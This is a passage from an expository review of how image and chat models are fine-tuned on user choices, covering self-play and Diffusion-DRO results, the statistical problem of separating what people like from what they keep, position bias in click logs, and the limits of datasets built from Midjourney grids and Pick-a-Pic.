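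In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on the winners in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of image pairs with a human choice for each. By automatic scores, plain fine-tuning on the winners beat the original model on 73.2% of prompts. Diffusion-DPO, which also learns from the losing images, beat it on 84.8%. Self-play beat it on 91.6% after three rounds, without using the losing images.

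These figures are less impressive than they look. Yuan and colleagues checked the four scores on 500 prompts from the training data and found that PickScore agreed with the human choice 74% of the time, while the Aesthetic score agreed 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Self-play's largest lead over Diffusion-DPO was on the Aesthetic score, where it won on 86.8% of prompts, compared with 62.4% on PickScore. The training pictures also came from two other generators, so some of the improvement may come from imitating them. The one-round formula doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes that people choose among the model's own samples.

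### Diffusion-DRO

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, published a single-stage alternative in October 2025. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and learns to do so by predicting the noise that the training program has added to a picture. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, compares prediction errors on "expert" pictures and on pictures from a recent copy of the model:

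A = (original model's error)² − (new model's error)² on an expert picture

B = (original model's error)² − (new model's error)² on the copy's picture

loss = max(m, B − A).

The copy's own prediction serves as the correct noise for its picture. Raising A is ordinary fine-tuning, and lowering B pushes the new model away from its recent behaviour. Training on a pair stops once A exceeds B by the threshold m, set at −0.001.

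In the experiments, the copy was refreshed after every update. If the code follows the published algorithm, the new model and the copy are identical at the start of each step, so the squared difference between their predictions has a slope of zero. The copy's pictures would then affect training only by changing when the threshold stops training on an expert picture, so the gain over plain fine-tuning might come from the threshold.

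Wu and colleagues chose the expert pictures by scoring about a million images from Pick-a-Pic with HPSv2, an automatic predictor of human preference, and taking the top 500. The expert pictures are therefore not ones that users kept, despite the paper's title. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which Diffusion-DRO scored higher than each alternative. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

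| Compared with | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 88.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same 500 pictures | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| Self-play (Yuan and colleagues) | 56.2 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the 500, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Plain fine-tuning on 500 pictures was a strong baseline. In a human study, most judges preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original model on 45 of 60 prompts. It also won on 34 of 60 against Diffusion-DPO with prior fine-tuning, but that margin could easily be due to chance.

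### Liked, or worth keeping

The main objection to all of this is that people may not choose by r alone. Suppose they choose by r(x) + b(x), where b(x) is how worth keeping an output is, apart from how much they like it. A picture might suit a phone's lock screen or be odd enough to send to a friend. The large-K result then becomes

p₁(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(r(x) + b(x)),

and the model learns to produce what people keep. If people like watercolours and sketches equally but find watercolours twice as worth keeping, fine-tuning leads to the same 58%, 63% and 67% as before.

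The log of portraits and diagrams fits this pattern exactly if r is the logarithm of the share that people like and b is the logarithm of the propensity. Diagrams have an r that is 0.41 higher, but portraits have a b that is 1.61 higher. So r + b is 1.20 higher for portraits, which makes them 3.3 times as common among the kept images. Self-play would not help, because its target is the same kept images.

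Defenders of plain fine-tuning can reply that a forced choice within one prompt removes whatever part of b the candidates share. If every candidate has the same b, then exp(b) multiplies the top and bottom of Luce's formula and cancels:

exp(r(x) + b) / Σ exp(r(xⱼ) + b) = exp r(x) / Σ exp r(xⱼ).

When someone asks for a diagram and has to pick one of four, their reluctance to save diagrams, even if they rarely save them, can't affect which one they pick, because it applies equally to all four.

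Real users can usually decline to keep anything, so their reluctance affects how many diagrams enter the dataset, but it hardly changes the mix of kinds. In the watercolour example, if people keep a picture from only a quarter of the grids of four, watercolours make up 66% of the kept pictures instead of 63%, because people are more likely to keep something from a grid with more watercolours.

A generator learns which outputs to produce for a given prompt, so extra portrait prompts give it more practice at portraits without teaching it to answer a request for a diagram with a portrait. Similarly, for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, if users copy factual answers more often than open-ended ones, but copy liked answers to the same prompt equally often, the difference cancels within each prompt. This is an advantage over a reward model that has to compare answers to different prompts.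 The protection is incomplete, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and what it learns from well-represented prompts may affect its answers to others.

The reply fails when b differs between candidates for the same prompt. A user may understand the plainest of four diagrams best but save the most colourful one to show a colleague. An answer with a ready-made block of code is easier to copy than an equally good explanation in prose. Fine-tuning will favour the colourful diagram and the block of code, and nobody can tell from the choices alone that users kept them mostly for reasons other than liking them.

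Developers can also lose the protection against favoring easy prompts when they select the training data. Pick-a-Pic records a choice between two pictures for the same prompt, so using the winner from every pair would have included the hard prompts. Wu and colleagues instead took the 500 highest-scoring pictures across all prompts as expert examples. They acknowledge that simple prompts tend to produce better pictures and so supply more of these examples, which may leave the model good only in limited domains.

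## Whether a log alone can separate preference from propensity

A generator trained on kept outputs learns whatever made people keep them. To correct for this, a developer needs to know how much of it was liking, and a log alone doesn't contain that information. If people keep only what they like, the developer can estimate only the product of preference and propensity from the log. More data makes that estimate more precise but doesn't help separate the two factors.

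In the log of portraits and diagrams, people kept 20% of the portraits and 6% of the diagrams. Here are three explanations that fit:

| Explanation | Portraits liked | Propensity for portraits | Diagrams liked | Propensity for diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits liked less | 40% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Both liked equally | 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.12 |
| Portraits liked more | 80% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.30 |

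The log does set some limits. People must like at least 20% of the portraits and 6% of the diagrams, since they can't keep more than they like. They kept portraits 3.3 times as often, so they like portraits more unless the propensity for portraits is over 3.3 times that for diagrams. In the original example, it is five times as high. A developer who could rule out a ratio above 3.3 could rank the two without knowing the exact propensities.

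### Swapping the two factors

Joint estimation chooses the models of preference and propensity that make the log most probable. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, depends only on the product of the two models. Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that multiplying one model by a constant and dividing the other by it, or swapping the two models, leaves the likelihood unchanged. All three rows of the table have a log-likelihood of −363.7 on the 1,000 images. Swapping the factors in the first row gives the same log-likelihood, but the estimated share of images that people like becomes 50% for portraits and 10% for diagrams, which reverses the ranking.

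Weng and Engelhard study medical records that end before some patients are diagnosed, so a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may not have been diagnosed yet. In their main simulation, 4,000 patients had four features. Two determined whether a patient would ever develop the condition, and the other two how soon a diagnosis would come. The researchers ran the EM method of Bekker and colleagues, which fits one model of who has the condition and another of who gets diagnosed, and let both models use all four features. The average AUC for predicting the condition was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy did much better, at 0.81.

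In a variant where the features did not affect the time to diagnosis, the same EM method's AUC fell to 0.24, meaning the method mostly ranked patients backwards. Weng and Engelhard think the propensity model learns faster because it trains directly on who got a diagnosis, so it picks up the pattern the other model should have learned.

### Assumptions that break the tie

**A constant propensity** settles the order of preference, because people must then be more likely to like the outputs they keep more often. This assumption rules out all three rows of the table, since each row gives portraits and diagrams different propensities. Weng and Engelhard mention a weaker assumption, "invariance of order", under which the outputs people are more likely to like are also the ones they are more likely to keep. The weaker assumption also puts portraits first, which is wrong in the original example.

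**Outputs that people are certain to like** show the propensity directly, as the portraits of a user's own dog did earlier. Each group of outputs with its own propensity needs an output like this, and the estimate will be wrong if people don't always like it. If people like only half of the pictures of their dog and keep half of those, the developer will estimate a propensity of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The estimated share of portraits that people like then doubles from 40% to 80%, which is higher than the correct 60% for diagrams.

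**Separate inputs** can keep the preference model from learning propensity and the propensity model from learning preference. When Weng and Engelhard restricted the propensity model to the two features that affected the time to diagnosis, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.90, as good as a model trained on the true labels. If preference also doesn't depend on the inputs to propensity, as relevance doesn't depend on position in search, only a common multiplier remains unknown, and it doesn't change the ranking. If preference does depend on them, each group with its own propensity has its own unknown multiplier. The log could then be used to rank portraits among themselves and diagrams among themselves, but not to compare portraits with diagrams.

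Medical researchers can also use the timing of diagnoses. A model that did so reached an AUC of 0.89 in the main simulation, without anyone specifying which features mattered. This works if the records run until new diagnoses have almost stopped, because patients who are still undiagnosed are then probably healthy. Timestamps would help less with saved images. They could show that few people will save a picture after the first week, but they wouldn't distinguish someone who likes a picture and never saves it from someone who dislikes it.

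**A parametric form** fixes the shapes of the two functions in advance. This makes the double logistic model of Furmańczyk and colleagues identifiable, except that the log can't show which function is preference and which is propensity. The logistic shape rules out rescaling because halving a logistic function gives a curve that levels off at 50%, and no logistic function does that unless it is flat. But the shape also implies that people like almost everything at sufficiently extreme values of the features, so the model again relies on outputs that people are certain to like, even if the log contains none.

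### The same result at different ranks

Separating relevance from the effect of position takes less guesswork in search logs, since some results appear at more than one rank. In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) represent each rank as a dot and connect two dots if some result appeared at both ranks. They proved that clicks determine relevance up to a common multiplier if and only if every dot can be reached from every other through these connections. If rank 3 is isolated, an analyst could halve the relevance of everything shown there, double the rank's estimated exposure, and match the clicks just as well.

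A model can predict clicks accurately and still estimate relevance poorly. In one simulation, where the ranks fell into two disconnected groups, three standard joint methods predicted the click probabilities almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with the truth. Moving one result from one group to the other and collecting clicks on it there raised all three correlations to at least 0.98.

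An analyst who cannot run such an experiment can assume that two neighbouring ranks, one from each group, get equal attention. This gave a correlation of 0.975 in the simulation, but it works less well when attention to the two ranks differs.

The condition gets harder to meet as analysts account for more influences on clicks, because each combination of influences needs its own dot. A more realistic model of attention can therefore make relevance impossible to recover. When Chen and colleagues combined position with the type of result in TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, they got 20,704 dots in 2,900 disconnected groups.

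### When similar results are enough

Since generated pictures rarely repeat, it would be more useful if similar items could stand in for identical ones. *Unidentified and Confounded?* works out when they can, for two-tower models of search. These models add a score for the position, θ_k, to a score for the result's relevance, r, and turn the sum into a click probability:

P(click at rank k) = σ(θ_k + r).

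The click probability depends on the sum of a result's preference score r and its rank's propensity score θ. If a result appears only at rank 2, you can raise its r by 1 and lower θ₂ by 1 without changing its click probability. If it also appears at rank 1, θ₁ must fall by 1 too. Once results that swap ranks connect all the ranks, every θ must shift by the same amount, which doesn't change the order of the results by r.

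A model that learns a separate relevance score for each search-document pair always needs these swaps. A model that calculates relevance from features can do without them if relevance is a continuous function of the features and the results' features overlap between ranks in a way that connects all the ranks. Suppose two nearly identical results appear at ranks 1 and 2. A continuous model must give them nearly the same relevance, so it must attribute most of the difference in clicks to position. The shifts at the two ranks can then differ by at most 2L times the distance between the two results' features, where L is the fastest rate at which relevance can change.

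The researchers checked this with a million simulated search sessions, using document features from the search engine Bing. Models that used these features recovered the true effect of position even when the order of results never changed. A model with separate scores for each pair recovered it only when some rankings were random.

Overlap is harder to get in practice. Close matches become rarer as a model uses more features, and a deep network can give very different scores to two nearly identical items. Other influences on attention also multiply the groups that need connecting. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 groups.

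The study also explains why rankers in earlier experiments got steadily worse as the logging policy improved. The researchers traced the decline to models that were *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of their parameters could reproduce the true click probabilities. Missing connections can't fully account for the decline, because it was gradual, whereas ranks are either connected or not.

Training stops when a model's errors, weighted by how often the policy showed each result at each rank, cancel out for every result and every rank. If the model can match every click probability, all the errors are zero and the weights make no difference. A misspecified model has errors left over, and the policy then affects which parameters make them cancel. Suppose users like recent articles and the policy puts those first, but the model's inputs don't include dates. The top results then get more clicks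 than the model's relevance estimates explain, and training attributes the excess to position.

The simulations included three kinds of misspecification. In the first, a linear model was used for users whose preferences weren't linear. In the second, the model had only 100 of the 136 features that the policy used. In the third, the policy sorted results by expert ratings, which the features can't fully predict. In all three cases, the estimates of position bias got worse as the rankings became less random. They were just as bad when the policy put the worst results on top, so the errors don't depend on the rankings being good. Some of the earlier experiments had sorted by expert ratings, and the decline was much smaller when the researchers used a trained ranker instead.

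Weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of appearing at that rank removed the policy's influence, provided the rankings had some randomness, but it didn't remove the error caused by misspecification itself. All the clicks were simulated, so the study can't measure how badly such models fit real users.

### Feedback that includes dislikes

Adding a thumbs-down button might seem to solve the problem, since the log would then contain dislikes. But Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show that it leaves too many unknowns. Let q be the share of a chatbot's answers on some topic that users find satisfactory. Let r₊ be the chance that a satisfied user leaves feedback, and r₋ the same chance for a dissatisfied one. The log shows two quantities:

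thumbs up per answer = q × r₊

thumbs down per answer = (1 − q) × r₋.

That makes two equations with three unknowns. If 5% of answers get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, users may like half of the answers, and rate 10% of the ones they like and 20% of the ones they dislike. They may also like 80% of the answers, and rate about 6% of the ones they like and 50% of the ones they dislike.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether rough knowledge of the response rates could make up for the missing equation. They started with 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, sorted them by topic and discarded about half because they fitted no topic. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which gave a true quality of 62.5%. They then simulated feedback in which dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, by a factor that varied between topics, up to a set maximum.

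Their main model is Bayesian, so it starts from *priors*, which describe how plausible different values are before taking the data into account. It is also hierarchical, so its estimates for topics with little feedback also draw on data from the other topics. Its priors put r₊ at around 7% and r₋ at around 2.5 times that, but include no specific guess about q. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true quality, in percentage points.

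| Largest ratio of r₋ to r₊ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs that were up | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Hierarchical model with weak priors | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Hierarchical model with priors on response rates | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

With informative priors on the response rates, the estimates were 4 to 13 points off. At a maximum ratio of 10, the four models without such priors were 22 to 33 points off. The abstract says the raw average was 25 to 43 points off throughout, but the results in the paper range from 2.5 to 43. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the raw average was more accurate than the model with informative priors.

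The simulation also favored the priors, because it drew r₊ from a range of 2% to 12%, whose average is exactly the 7% that the model assumed. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest doubling the rate of thumbs up to get a central value for r₊, and dividing thumbs down by thumbs up to get one for the ratio. This shortcut assumes that q is about 50%. With 5% thumbs up and 10% thumbs down, it gives an r₊ of 10% and a ratio of 2. Putting these values back into the equations gives a q of exactly 50%, as it would for any product.

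Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess about q. That is reasonable, but wide priors also make the estimate less precise. In 50 repetitions of the simulation, the model's 95% interval always contained the true quality, but it was typically about 40 points wide. Checking the models' predictions would not have exposed a bad estimate either, because a simpler model that was 26 points off predicted held-out feedback almost as well as the best one.

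### Testing for a constant propensity

Developers may want to test SCAR before relying on it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, devised a test based on the fact that, under SCAR, kept outputs are a random sample of liked ones. The log doesn't show which outputs people liked, so the test relies on guesses about which ones those were.

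1. Take the class prior as known, which gives the number of liked outputs.
2. Train a classifier to predict what people keep. Count every kept output as liked, then add the unkept outputs with the highest predictions until the number is right.
3. Repeatedly draw artificial sets of "kept" outputs at random from this group, to see how much such sets differ from the group by chance.
4. Reject SCAR if the real kept outputs differ from the group more than about 95% of the artificial sets do.

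The version that Teisseyre and colleagues recommend compares the features one at a time. On seven real datasets with simulated labels, it wrongly rejected SCAR at most 5% of the time. When the propensity depended moderately on one feature, it detected this in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. Overestimating the class prior often led to false rejections.

The second step is risky when people like some outputs of every kind and dislike others. SCAR holds in the modified image log, where people keep 26% of the liked images of either kind. They keep diagrams more often because they like more of them, so the test would add 370 unkept diagrams to the 130 kept images. Diagrams would then make up 90% of the images the test counts as liked, compared with 60% of the images people kept, so the test would wrongly reject SCAR.

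Without that guess, only an impossible result can disprove SCAR. Under SCAR, the share of portraits that people like is their keep rate divided by the label frequency c. In the original log, people kept 13% of all images, so if they like a share α of all images, c is 0.13/α and the share of portraits they like is 0.20α/0.13. This exceeds 100% if α is above 65%, so a reliable survey showing that people like 80% of all images would rule SCAR out. But the true α is 50%, which gives the 77% and 23% from earlier. Those figures are wrong but possible, so even an accurate survey would not reveal the mistake.

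### Collecting the missing data

A developer who can't defend any of these assumptions needs new data. One option is to display some outputs at random, which separates exposure from preference. This can take few changes. If the ranks fall into K disconnected groups, Chen and colleagues' method connects them with only K − 1 swaps, whereas earlier methods often shuffled the results of every search.

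Some users will still see poor results near the top, and each swap has to run long enough to measure click rates. According to their variance formula, a result with click rates of 3% and 1.2% at the two ranks needs about 12 times as many showings as one with click rates of 30% and 12%. Random display also can't be used to measure how often people who see and like a picture bother to save it.

To find that out, a developer has to ask users whether they liked the outputs. The sample should be drawn at random from outputs that people did not keep, including those of users who kept nothing. For the original log, users would say they liked 25% of the unkept portraits and 57% of the unkept diagrams. Adding the kept images gives the correct 40% and 60%. With 100 honest answers about each kind, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so 200 answers would probably be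 enough to settle the question, while millions of log entries would not.

The questions interrupt people, however, and those who answer may not be typical. If dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to answer, the 57% would appear as 35%. Paying for answers and following up with people who ignored the first request would reduce this bias, at some expense. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking estimates against a small set of conversations that people have rated for quality. Hired raters would answer every question, but they may not share the users' tastes.

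Another option is to have users compare outputs side by side. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. Both answers are on the screen, and choosing one takes no more effort than choosing the other, so most of the reasons for an uneven propensity disappear. But the company has to generate a second answer, and it loses the quality control that it has with paid raters. Users may click on either answer just to get on with their work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this as

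P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the share of people who would prefer A after reading both answers, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention.

This is another product of two unknowns. If users choose A 60% of the time, p could be 0.6 with full attention or 1 with η = 0.2. In this model, carelessness hides the strength of a preference but doesn't reverse it. A wins more than half the time in both cases, so we can still infer which option users prefer, which we can't do from the log of portraits and diagrams.

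To estimate attentiveness, Cai and Li generate the two answers with a better and a worse model and measure how often each user picks the better model's answer. They also need to know how often attentive people pick it, and suggest estimating this from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. A few tens may be too few if the models are close in quality. With 50 labels, an estimated rate of 60% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and if the true rate were 50%, users' choices would contain no information about attentiveness.

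These comparisons also only cover answers to the same request, so they can show which of two diagrams people prefer, but not whether people like either one, or whether they like diagrams more than portraits.

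## Assumptions tested on images picked from a grid

Midjourney gives users four pictures for every prompt, so a user who enlarges one has usually passed over three others made for the same request. ChatGPT shows users two answers side by side only when the company wants a comparison. The assumptions behind learning from kept outputs should therefore be most likely to hold for image grids like Midjourney's.

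### How enlargements became datasets

Anyone could download the prompts, grids and enlarged pictures from Midjourney's public Discord channels. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 4,692,751 images for 1,730,639 different prompts this way for *JourneyDB*. Ferbach and colleagues, who use the dataset to illustrate how people select a model's outputs, say it includes only images that users enlarged.

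The picked pictures alone were enough for Sun and colleagues to test how well programs understand generated pictures, but they are a poor basis for learning what people like. In the earlier example, a model drew watercolours half the time, each watercolour had twice the weight of a sketch, and 63% of the pictures that people picked from grids of four were watercolours. The picked pictures would have the same share of watercolours if the model drew 63% watercolours and people had no preference. The two cases differ in the passed-over pictures, of which 46% are watercolours in the first case and 63% in the second.

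JourneyDB also has 2.7 images per prompt on average. Some of these probably come from people running a prompt again, and others from people enlarging several pictures in one grid. The second case doesn't fit a model where each person picks one of the four pictures.

Some other collections cover the full grids. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' collection pairs each prompt with its grid and includes users' enlargement commands. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) splits each grid into single images and records each one's position, from top left to bottom right, but its data fields don't include which image the user enlarged.

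### What people enlarged, and what they typed next

Don-Yehiya and colleagues downloaded 693,528 Midjourney prompts, then removed those that weren't in English or included reference images. Among the rest, the prompts that led to an enlargement differed slightly from the others:

| Average | Enlarged | Not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Words per prompt | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Words per sentence | 14.2 | 12.6 |
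| "Magic words", as a share of all words | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

Magic words are terms like "8K" and "highly detailed" that add little content but that many users believe improve the picture. The enlarged prompts had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their text more easily. The concreteness of the words made no significant difference.

A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had enlarged a picture 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the pictures was right 55.6% of the time. The prompt classifier's advantage is odd, since users decide after looking at the pictures. It may be because the image classifier was small. But users who write long, careful prompts may also have a use for the picture in mind, and so more reason to enlarge it. In that case, prompt length partly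 predicts a user's propensity to enlarge pictures, and a reward model trained on enlargements would treat that propensity as picture quality. The study didn't account for differences between users, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also grouped consecutive prompts into "threads", or attempts at the same picture, by how many words the prompts shared. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users gradually wrote longer and more predictable prompts with more magic words. They may have been adding details they had left out at first, or learning which phrases Midjourney responds to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find evidence for both, and warn that the second is a problem for anyone who reuses the data, because a model trained on enlarged pictures and their prompts would learn from language people had already adapted to the previous model.

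Threads averaged 1.58 prompts, of which only 0.4 led to an enlargement, so users enlarged nothing in at least 60% of threads. This casts doubt on the assumption in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) that the last version of a prompt is the one that satisfied the user, since people also stop when they give up. The paper gathered 8,290,132 text-image pairs from Midjourney's Discord server, with links to each user's earlier and later actions.

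### Two datasets from 2023

Researchers also collected choices to train models on. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023), which introduced the Human Preference Score, took 25,205 choices from the Stable Foundation channel on Discord. A choice was the picture a user sent back to the generator for refinement. Users mostly chose among four pictures and couldn't declare a tie.

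For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app instead. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. In a pilot, the researchers had also tried showing two or four pictures without a tie option. Showing two pictures with a tie option gave the best user engagement and the most agreement between raters.

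The model PickScore was trained on 583,747 of the 968,965 judgments that the app had gathered from 6,394 users when the paper was written. In training, a tie counted as half a win for each picture. In testing, the model got half a point if it declared a tie and the user didn't, or the reverse, which is why random guessing scores above 50% in the results below.

| | Human Preference Score | Pick-a-Pic |
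|---|---|---|
| Pictures to choose from | Mostly four | Two |
| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of other people | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 26.1% | 56.8% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but they acknowledge that the people it beat, their own friends and coworkers, didn't know what the user had been trying to make. The participants' 68% accuracy mainly reflects how hard it is to guess a stranger's choice from the prompt and the pictures.

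In Pick-a-Pic, the winning picture stays on the screen, so it may already have beaten several others by the time the user makes the next choice. The formula for one round of training on kept outputs instead assumes that each choice is among fresh, independent samples.

### More raters per pair

*FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training fast image generators, still uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs. Newer datasets tend to rely less on single clicks. For *HPSv3* (2025), Ma, Shui and colleagues paid 9 to 19 people to judge each pair. These raters first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95%.

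They made an exception for Midjourney, taking users' picks on Discord directly as labels for about 150,000 of their 1.5 million training pairs. One user's click therefore counted as much as a near-unanimous panel did for other pairs. The new dataset's test set contains no Midjourney picks, so the model's 76.9% accuracy on it doesn't show how well the model predicts choices from a grid. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the new model scored 72.8%, only 2.3 points higher than PickScore, although the new model is built on a much larger one.

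Strict filtering makes labels more reliable, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead learns those differences by fitting separate preferences for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons. *TASTE* (2026) has designers judge graphic designs on colour harmony, typography, mood and other criteria, as well as overall preference. Unlike a single click on a grid, these separate judgments can show why a design won.

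### Known alternatives, unknown reasons

All four pictures in a grid appear together at the same size, so their exposure is close to equal. Positivity therefore holds as far as exposure goes, and an analyst with the full grid knows what the alternatives were. But both points apply only within one grid. A user who runs three versions of a prompt and then enlarges a picture from the last grid has passed over eleven pictures, only three of which are in that grid. People also can't pick a kind of picture that the generator never produces.

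A constant propensity is much less plausible, at least across prompts. Suppose the pictures in a grid are good or bad independently of one another. Users would enlarge something from 25% of grids if they liked 7% of pictures and always enlarged one when the grid contained a picture they liked, or if they liked half of all pictures and enlarged one from only 27% of such grids. We can't tell these cases apart from the log. It also doesn't record what the user wanted the picture for, so it's hard to believe that the propensity depends only on recorded features.

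Choosing within a grid removes the part of the propensity that all four pictures share, but it doesn't show whether the chosen picture was any good. None of the datasets above records whether users liked the picture they enlarged. Midjourney's users can decline to enlarge anything, but the Human Preference Score dataset contains only prompts where somebody chose. Some people need more than one grid to find a suitable picture. A participant interviewed for *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) often looked at "20 images, sometimes more" before choosing one for a presentation.

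The meaning of a click on Midjourney's U1 to U4 buttons has also changed. In early versions, grids contained low-resolution pictures, and each button produced a larger version of one of them. Packt's *My first prompt*, a guide for beginners, says that grids began to contain full-resolution pictures with version 5. Midjourney's help page *Upscalers* explains that the buttons now separate a picture from its grid, and that enlarging it takes a further step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected their data just before version 5, so their users were asking for an enlargement. In later logs, the same click may mean only that the user wanted a closer look.

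A user may also upscale a picture because something in it needs fixing. Another Midjourney help page describes a button under an upscaled picture that lets the user redraw part of it. This problem affects the whole Human Preference Score dataset, because every choice in it is a request for refinement. People presumably choose the most promising picture to refine, which is not necessarily one they would keep.

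A company with the full record could use what users did after picking an image. Midjourney's enlargement tools use processing time from the user's subscription, up to twice as much as making the original grid, so a user who enlarges a picture probably likes it. A user who redraws the face probably thought something was wrong with it. A survey of a few hundred users could test these guesses.

### Does the slot matter?

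No one appears to have published counts of how often Midjourney's users press each of the four enlargement buttons. Such counts would be a good test of whether position affects choice. If Midjourney doesn't sort the pictures by quality, users should choose each slot 25% of the time, and any clear departure from that would be an effect of position. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected enlargement commands for about 42,000 prompts. With one choice per prompt, the standard error of a slot's share would be only 0.2 percentage points.

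The closest evidence about people comes from an astronomy project, *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025), which paid 30 people to pick the telescope images that looked most like a reference image. The images were in random order, but reviewers favoured the positions nearest the reference. This bias was strongest in the last round, where they chose among three images that were often very alike. White and Peek suspect the bias occurs when no option seems better than the others. But their reviewers each judged about 28,000 pages on average, and may have looked less carefully than people who want a picture for themselves.

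*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimates that the top-left product on a shopping page gets the most attention. That page requires scrolling, and the estimate relies on a language model's judgments of relevance, so it is weak evidence about four pictures on one screen. Models that judge pictures can have a strong position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a version of Qwen chose the first picture in 44.8% of calls when asked to give only its choice, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly. This isn't evidence about users, but it matters if a developer replaces them with a model.

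Even a real position effect would do less harm here than in search, where the best guesses go at the top. If pictures are placed at random, favouring a slot doesn't favour any kind of picture. If a fifth of users always enlarged the top-left picture, the share of watercolours among the picks would fall from 63% to 60%, so the preference for them would look weaker but wouldn't reverse. Pick-a-Pic is more vulnerable to position effects because the previous winner stays on the screen and only its rival changes.

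### When three of the four look alike

Luce's rule is less accurate when people's picks are split among similar pictures, and the pictures in a grid are often very similar. *T-DIG* (2026) tries to make generators produce more varied pictures because four to eight images generated for one prompt can look much the same.

Suppose a grid contains three nearly identical watercolours and one sketch, and people prefer watercolours to sketches two to one. Under Luce's rule the weights are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the sketch is picked one time in seven. But people might first decide which style they want and then take any picture in that style, in which case the sketch would be picked one time in three.

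This can reverse the preference a reward model learns. A common way to turn a grid into training pairs is to match the winner against each picture it beat. When the sketch wins, this gives three pairs in which it beats a watercolour, but when a watercolour wins, it gives only one pair in which the sketch loses. In the vote-splitting case, three such grids would on average give three pairs that the sketch wins and two that it loses. The model would estimate that people prefer sketches to watercolours 60% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If Luce's rule held, the same procedure would give the correct 33%.

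Fine-tuning on the winners has a milder problem. Sketches make up 25% of the pictures in these grids. Under Luce's rule, training on the picks would cut their share to 14%, but with vote splitting the share would rise to 33%. People would keep the sketch partly because it was the only one in the grid, so the higher share might be good for variety but would be a poor measure of how much they like sketches.

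Ferbach and colleagues assume that choices from a grid follow Luce's rule, but they don't test this. A log that records every picture in each grid would allow a test. Under the rule, the odds of a person picking a sketch over any particular watercolour should be the same whether the grid has one watercolour or three. If the odds rise with the number of watercolours, the watercolours are drawing choices away from each other more than from the sketch. JourneyDB can't be used for this test because it doesn't include the pictures people didn't pick.

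## Assumptions tested on images and conversations shared in public

A log of image grids can include the three pictures a user didn't choose. But when people post a picture on social media or publish a link to a conversation, outsiders have no record of the outputs that stayed private, so they can't calculate what share of all outputs people posted.

Several other steps affect what ends up in a public dataset, and a pattern in the data can come from any of them. A user types a prompt, gets an output and decides whether to post it. The platform's ranking determines how many people see the post, and some of them react. Months later, a researcher searches for posts of that kind and finds some of them.

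### From prompt to dataset

For *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) searched Twitter for 19 hashtags, such as #midjourney and #aiart, and found about 2.2 million tweets from January 2021 to March 2023. After dropping duplicates and tweets without downloadable photos, they had 805,650 images. People who add such hashtags presumably want strangers to find their pictures, so the search missed anyone who posted for friends without a tag. About 10% of the images were unavailable because their tweets had been deleted or removed. The collection may also contain ordinary photos and screenshots posted under the same hashtags.

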